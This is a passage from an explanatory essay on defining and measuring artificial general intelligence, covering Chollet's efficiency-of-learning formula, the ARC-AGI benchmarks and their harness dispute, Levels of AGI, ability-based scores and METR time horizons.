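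The resource argument is better, but it works only to the extent that tasks have nothing in common. If algebra helps with physics, effort spent on algebra improves both. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but stress that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The positive correlations between AI benchmarks don't show which effect is larger, because a bigger model has more capacity for everything.

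In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They note that this is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but they refuse to call such a system general and reject human performance as the standard.

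This is an odd retreat from generality, because exceeding people at *any* human task is more than many definitions of AGI require. The proposal also leaves "useful" undefined, as its authors admit, although they reject other definitions for being hard to assess. A system will learn some tasks faster than others, so measuring its overall learning speed requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. The proposal doesn't provide these weights, unlike Legg and Hutter's definition.

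### Generality over which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this gap affects every definition. On this account, the claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use.

The central proof starts with an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent meets the standard for AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but fails it if only the second does. Requiring a high average score no matter how often each task comes up doesn't help, because the agent's worst task might be the only one that comes up. The guaranteed average is therefore the agent's score on its worst task.

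Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, weighted by frequency, and an agent fails at one task. If that task grows to 6% of the total, the agent's success rate is at most 94%, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar says arbitrarily small shifts can have this effect, but the proof requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% here. A smaller shift would disqualify only an agent already near the limit.

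These results are close to trivial, which is a mathematical strength. They show that calling a system "general" is incomplete without specifying a distribution of tasks. They also fit the earlier results, since Legg and Hutter's weights are one such distribution and changing the reference machine changes the distribution. But the proofs use artificial distributions, such as one that contains a single task. A person is more general than a thermostat on any mixture of tasks that anyone would care about, and the proofs don't show that switching between realistic mixtures would much change which systems count as general.

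### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, two months before the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

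Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the tasks it is learning. He argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models approximate such an architecture. He replied to the chess example that people *invented* chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

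The theoretical part of this reply is weak. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop could also run any learning program, so the standard doesn't distinguish people from laptops. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a related objection, that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, limits on memory, time and attention let it solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice.

Most possible problems never come up. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, but nearly all of them look like static, and nobody needs to tell one patch of static from another. The problems that do come up involve objects that persist, causes that repeat, and other people. A learner that exploits this shared structure can be general over the tasks that occur in the world while failing at almost every mathematically possible task. Humans invented chess and aircraft, which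 is good evidence that human learning works far beyond the tasks that shaped it.

Such a learner could even do better than AIXI on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that some agents do so because they start with knowledge of Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. AIXI treats every computable world as possible, so it would have to learn about roads from scratch.

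The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both accept the no-free-lunch theorems and that finite systems specialise, and LeCun's paper acknowledges that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis applies it to a learner that handles the world's tasks well, while LeCun would reserve it for one that handles every possible task well, which by his own argument can't exist. Since no one is trying to build a system that excels at distinguishing one pattern of random noise from another, Hassabis's usage seems more helpful, provided that the speaker says which tasks are included.

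The other part is an empirical disagreement about how much the useful tasks have in common. If they share a lot, one broad system can learn a new task from less data than a specialist needs, which makes breadth worthwhile. A specialist does better with the same resources if the tasks share little, and breadth is then mostly a disadvantage. The theorems don't resolve this, because they cover all possible tasks and the disagreement is only about the tasks people want done.

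## General intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

How much data a system needs to learn something new is also the basis of a rival definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, starts from the observation that developers can make a system skilled at a task in two ways. They can build in knowledge, as IBM did when it wrote chess expertise into Deep Blue, or they can supply so much practice that the system rarely encounters anything unfamiliar. Either way, the system may excel at that task but be unable to do a different one.

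Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, rather than the skill itself. He wanted a definition that could guide the design of tests, and he doesn't claim it is the only true one. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on it.

### Chollet's formula

In words, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

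and in symbols:

I = Avg over T of [ω × θ × Σ_C P(C) × GD / (P + E)]

T is a task, and C is one course of training the system might go through, with probability P(C). The sum includes only the courses that bring the system to the required skill level θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit. The value ω is a judgement about how much the task matters.

The other three quantities come from Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. If only 800 more bits are needed to write that program given the system, the system's priors (P) are 0.2. Experience (E) is the relevant information that the system gets from training and hasn't already learned, measured on the same scale. In Chollet's example, a fast learner masters a course in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, so the formula counts ten steps of experience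 for the first and all hundred for the second.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the good program that someone would still have to write, given the initial system and the simplest program that gets the training examples right. Chollet's example uses points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule, that positive numbers are true, fails on a later point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example relies on hindsight, since the short rule would have been right if the new point had been false, but it shows that the simplest program that fits the training examples can leave out information needed for later ones.

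Now take two systems that reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both have priors of 0.2, but the first needs 0.3 of experience and the second needs 1.0. With value and skill set to 1, their scores are:

first system = 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2

second system = 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5

Both would get the same result on an exam after training, but the first is 2.4 times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's measure. A program with the whole solution built in would also pass the exam. Its priors are 1 and it has nothing left to learn or generalise, so it scores 0 / (1 + 0) = 0.

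This score covers only a chosen set of tasks, unlike universal intelligence. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human minds are highly specialised. He compares them to human bodies, which evolved on the savanna and can climb Everest but would soon die on Venus. People quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that researchers should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, because that is the only scope anyone can assess.

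Nobody can calculate this score either, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which in turn depends on the choice of reference machine. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to approximate it. Their puzzles require only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as basic geometry and the understanding that objects persist and some things pursue goals. Each puzzle follows a new rule that the solver must learn from little information.

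### From static puzzles to games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to the unpaired one. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines, and the second grids are identical except that yellow fills every area the outlines fully enclose.

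ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format, but its puzzles combine more steps. In one, a small key links colours to numbers of holes, and the solver must count the holes in each larger shape and recolour it to match. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third benchmark, people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds on one from the second.

Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 until they learned to reason at length. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, which the rules allowed.

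ARC Prize suspects that practice later inflated scores on both benchmarks. Models receive the grids as digits, which ARC displays as colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize's instructions to Google's Gemini 3 mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning matched digits to the correct colours. This shows that Gemini's training data included a good deal of ARC material, but not how much that material raised its scores. A company could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times.

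ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a click, but is not told the goal. The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to move around to discover what the walls are, what the guards do, and what counts as winning.

The designers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. ARC Prize has made 25 games public and keeps another 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

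### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game. Reasoning is free, because only moves that affect the game count. The score for a level is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the baseline gets 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a game's total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

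These rules make middling scores hard to interpret. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, whom ARC Prize paid at least $115 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

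### The scores

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, its report on Astra, and the foundation's announcement of 4 December, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores are for the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

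| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which was achieved with a different harness.

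Astra also needed less experience than people. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In a game called s5i5, whose parts rotate and change length, it invented a shorthand for the game's state and its own plans. "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is an ordered list of changes to two coloured parts, and "rotate=(49,18)" records where to click to turn something. Other models write notes too, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. In tu93, with a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze and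 others for combat and patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This looks much more like building a model of the game than trying moves until something works.

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The harness dispute

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves. The standard one keeps the model's visible replies, which the model can use for notes, but discards the private reasoning behind each move. In July it also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A provider's adapter uses the memory features the company built for its own model. OpenAI's adapter keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses a long history instead of dropping the oldest part.

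OpenAI objected to the standard harness on 29 July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act, and its products keep that reasoning in the conversation. ARC Prize's harness showed Sol its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI changed the two settings that control this memory, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

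ARC Prize chose a minimal harness to make results comparable between companies, and because people can put their own intelligence into a harness. Its early tests supported the second reason. A Duke University harness developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Results on public games can be especially misleading. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia's harness raised Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on those games, but ARC Prize doesn't accept such scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, since anyone can study them in advance.

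OpenAI, by contrast, didn't design its two settings for these games. According to The Decoder, Chollet told OpenAI that general-purpose settings open to all users are fair, even if companies use different ones, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores, one to compare companies and one to show what a model can do with its developer's own memory features.

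Testing models with adapters instead of in the standard harness can reverse their ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points with adapters but trails it by eleven in the standard harness. With adapters, the leading models also score so close to 100% that the benchmark can no longer separate them.

### Whether memory is part of intelligence

Chollet's definition explicitly includes memory in the system whose learning it measures. A person who forgot every thought between moves would also learn games slowly, and we would call that a handicap in learning rather than an unfair test condition. But if a model normally has access to its earlier reasoning, a test harness that deletes this reasoning measures a damaged version of the system.

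ARC Prize reasonably replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with notes. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and people with poor memories often get by with a notebook. Some AI systems already do well this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model and run on a single graphics card without internet access. The entry records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

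Where the memory's contents come from seems to matter more. Notes, past reasoning and summaries come from the system's own experience of the game, so they are part of its learning. A strategy that a programmer wrote after studying the games is part of what Chollet calls the system's priors, and should lower the score. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of how well the whole system learns, although it reflects the model and its memory together.

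ARC Prize doesn't explain why the adapter helps so much. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter, against 35.2% in the standard harness. If that setting switches private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps how the adapter handles a long history.

A better harness also doesn't replace a better model. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve …* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four designs that differed in whether the agent had to write its theory of a game as running code and check it against past observations. Switching to a stronger model, or letting the model reason for longer, often made more difference than switching designs.

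### Whether earlier training should count

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the first move of a game and ignores everything the system learned before that. Chollet's formula takes earlier learning into account by treating any knowledge in a model's weights that helps with the game as priors, which lower the score. Irrelevant knowledge, such as what a model learned from millions of recipes, has almost no effect on the score.

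Ignoring broad pretraining seems fair when comparing models with adults. ARC Prize's testers had decades of experience with objects and goals, and many had presumably played computer games, but nobody adjusted their scores for this. Ignoring practice on thousands of imitation ARC games would not be fair, because Chollet warned about skill gained through sheer volume of training. The differences between the public and private games make simple memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out heavy practice on the general format. ARC Prize says it discounts such gains where it can, but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data.

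It is also unclear which learner the formula should judge. In 2019 Chollet described a program that trains neural networks to play games. He counted the training program as the intelligent system and each finished network as its product, with skill but no intelligence. That fitted networks that could play only the game they had trained on. But Astra works out the rules of a new game without any change to its weights, so the finished model is a learner too. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence that the finished model learns efficiently, but almost no evidence about the efficiency of training, which may take trillions of tokens.

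Some researchers have tried to do without pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for features such as objects, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. Commercial models scored higher but cost far more to run. The record in late 2025 was 54% at $30.57 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

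These projects show that a system can make some progress on ARC without training on internet text. But Vakde's model got its skill from practice on the same kind of puzzle, and Case and Danger's program got much of its skill from built-in knowledge, so neither is obviously more intelligent by Chollet's formula. A system's cost is a poor guide to its intelligence by this formula, because the formula counts information rather than computation.

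The results ARC Prize announced on 4 December show how quickly cheaper systems are catching up. Competitors must run their entries offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams passed the 85% target. The previous year's winner had scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the best entry reached 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

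### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a small sample of those skills. If the harness is fair, a low score shows that a system falls short of this definition. A system with a perfect score could still fall short on skills the games don't test.

The foundation also stresses that the games are deterministic and that each level has a definite win condition, though the player has to discover it. Because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one experiment can show what a button does. A manager trying to improve a failing school has neither advantage, because the same change may work one year and not the next, and people disagree about what would count as success.

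*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, objects more broadly that tests built on Chollet's definition risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Some evidence supports this. Astra's score in the standard harness was eight times Sol's, but TNW reports that on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which covers a much wider range of work, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. One index can miss real progress, and Epoch's index did show a gain, but an eightfold improvement in general learning ability ought to be easier to detect on other tests.

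Even so, the results show that AI systems can now work out unfamiliar rules and goals in games of this kind without far more trial and error than people need. In early 2026, it was still plausible that they couldn't. Critics of AGI claims now have to point to some other missing ability, and ARC Prize has chosen the ability to come up with new ideas. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

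## General intelligence as matching people across abilities and jobs

Most other definitions of AGI compare a machine with people over a wider range of tasks than puzzle games, and they have to choose which people. "Human-level" can mean the level of an average adult, of an expert in each field, or of all experts combined. An average adult can't read an X-ray or translate Finnish. A radiologist can read an X-ray but probably can't translate Finnish. No one person can do everything that all experts combined can do, so no individual meets the last standard.

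Few people are also above the median at everything. Suppose psychologists test many people on ten abilities. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. But the scores correlate, which is the pattern behind the g factor. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine that reached the median on all ten would therefore have fewer below-median scores than most people.

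### Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
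| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

The percentiles count only people who have the skill. If one adult in 100 can translate Finnish, a Competent translation system has to match the median translator, who translates it better than 99.5% of all adults. "Human-level" on this scale therefore means the level of a working specialist for specialised tasks and of an ordinary adult for tasks that nearly everyone can do.

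A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They don't require physical skills for generality, but they do require a system to be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

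Morris and colleagues define levels but don't provide a test for assigning systems to them. They don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass, except that the share should be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to deny the system a level. That is hard to reconcile with requiring it to pass only most tasks.

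According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object that the table has only two columns, narrow and general, when breadth comes in degrees. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, one of which requires a system to operate across most human cognitive domains.

The table is most useful for comparing other definitions. Morris and colleagues place Legg's old definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent AGI. They place OpenAI's, a system that outperforms people at paid work, nearer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be thinking of different rows of the table.

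### A score built from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its many co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses of mental tests. The theory puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, at the bottom. They adapted ten broad abilities to machines and gave each a weight of 10%, so the points below add up to a score out of 100.

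| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
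| Long-term memory storage | recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses of a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | pick the shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A score of 100% counts as AGI under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this score describes someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is much more than having a college degree. Few well-educated adults would reach it.

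The scores are estimates made by hand rather than results from a fixed dataset. The paper describes tasks, and anyone can use the best tests available at the time to check whether a model can do them. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test questions, but two graders could easily give the same model different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, with no models from 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores in the original table. Some of these scores are surely out of date, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the part of reasoning that involves working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and newer models can finish ARC-AGI-3 games that require much more than this.

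A test can also measure one thing in people and another in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that decades of standardisation make human tests repeatable but don't show that the tests remain valid for AI. For example, repeating a string of digits tests a person's short-term memory, which holds only a few digits, but a language model has the whole string in its input.

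### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The total also depends on how the ten scores are put together. Suppose a system scores 60% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54%

geometric mean = (60⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strengths compensate for a weakness. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

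Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between the two means by averaging over a whole family of them:

mean with exponent p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values punish weaknesses more. In the example above, p = 0.5 gives 48.6%. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58% is one point above the total in the table.)

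Fourati takes some support from 24% being close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which are about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive score, because a single zero would make the geometric mean 0%. With this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If the replacement score were a hundred times smaller, the mean would be about 10%.

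The measure gives odd results when applied to people. Someone blind from birth would score close to zero on visual processing, and the geometric mean would then put their general intelligence near zero, however good a lawyer or mathematician they were. A zero on one ability should bring the total to zero only if general intelligence is impossible without that ability. Vision evidently isn't necessary in this way, though memory more plausibly is.

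Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues for weighting abilities unequally. He sees general intelligence as a cluster of abilities along with the mechanisms that keep them together, much as shared ancestry and reproduction keep the traits of a species together. On his view, an ability should count for more if others depend on it. Memory should therefore count for more than speed, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

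His sample weights give long-term storage only 7%, even less than the 10% he objects to, and speed 6%. With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%, so the correction for its missing memory would raise its total by seven points. He bases the weights largely on how strongly each ability correlates with g in people. Correlations reflect only the differences between people, and almost everyone can remember yesterday, so human data can't show how much would be lost without that ability.

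### Memory in the model and memory around it

Reynolds's proposal for testing memory is better than his weights. The tester teaches a system something, tests its recall immediately, and tests it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, each time in a fresh session with no tools and no record of the lesson. If the system scores 80% at first and then 40%, 20% and 20%, it has kept 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of what it learned, for an average retention of 33%. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training would keep none of the lesson.

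Commercial products work around this by putting long records into the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), searching old documents, or having the model write notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer version of note-taking. In the company's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up, and the earlier text remains searchable.

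Models with added memory are already good at looking things up. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, and scores within 3.4 points of that with each of eight models, so the ability comes mostly from the software around the model. Using memory to do long tasks better is harder. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested a memory add-on with ten models on long tasks, and six did worse with it while four did about the same. All ten were open models, and stronger ones may use their notes better, as Astra seems to in games.

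Whether such memory counts depends on what is being tested. Reynolds would remove the supports in stages and see what the system can still do. In his invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 20% without its stored context, and another's falls only from 80% to 65% without its search tool. He credits the second with a real ability that the tool extends. Google DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and nobody uses the model alone. They admit the awkward consequence that a person with a calculator would count as more intelligent. Their approach is clearly the right one for deciding what a product can do, but Reynolds's is better for finding out whether a model learns from experience.

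### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues set out DeepMind's approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026). They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

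The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a lower standard than in the Hendrycks scheme, where a score of 100% corresponds to a "highly proficient" person. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

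The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, which avoids the dispute about weights. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. This standard is strict, because if the faculties correlated at 0.5, ten people in eleven would also fall below the median on at least one. But a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested, and few people would deny that it was generally intelligent.

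Burnell and colleagues scored no real system. Their three profiles are hypothetical, and they found that existing tests left too many gaps to produce a real one, especially in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four abilities and of executive functions, with the winners due on 1 June 2026. Designing tests is a step towards the first stage of the protocol, and data from human samples would still have to be collected afterwards.

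### AGI as doing people's work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". One advantage of this definition over a list of abilities is that an employer can judge work without a theory of the mind. But it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, and it is unclear whether a system qualifies once it *could* do most work or only once it does. Morris and colleagues prefer to count what a system could do, since laws or customs may keep a capable system out of a job.

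That distinction has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. The forecasts are old, and AI has advanced much faster than most researchers expected, but the same community gave answers 69 years apart to two versions of the question.

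The definition also once had legal force. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached it. That gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, which may be why the two companies later agreed on the profit target of $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI, and an end date is much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. A further amendment in spring 2026 made the licence non-exclusive through 2032, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026).

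### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on work by the length of the tasks AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may finish a task of that length much sooner than a person would.

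A version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. The curve that passes through both points is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (human time / 14.5 hours)^0.53)

By this formula, the model would succeed 37% of the time on a 40-hour task and reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employee who failed at half their two-day assignments would soon lose their job, so the 80% figure is closer to what most employers mean by being able to do a job. The 50% figure makes more sense where failure does little harm and someone can easily check the result.

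*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

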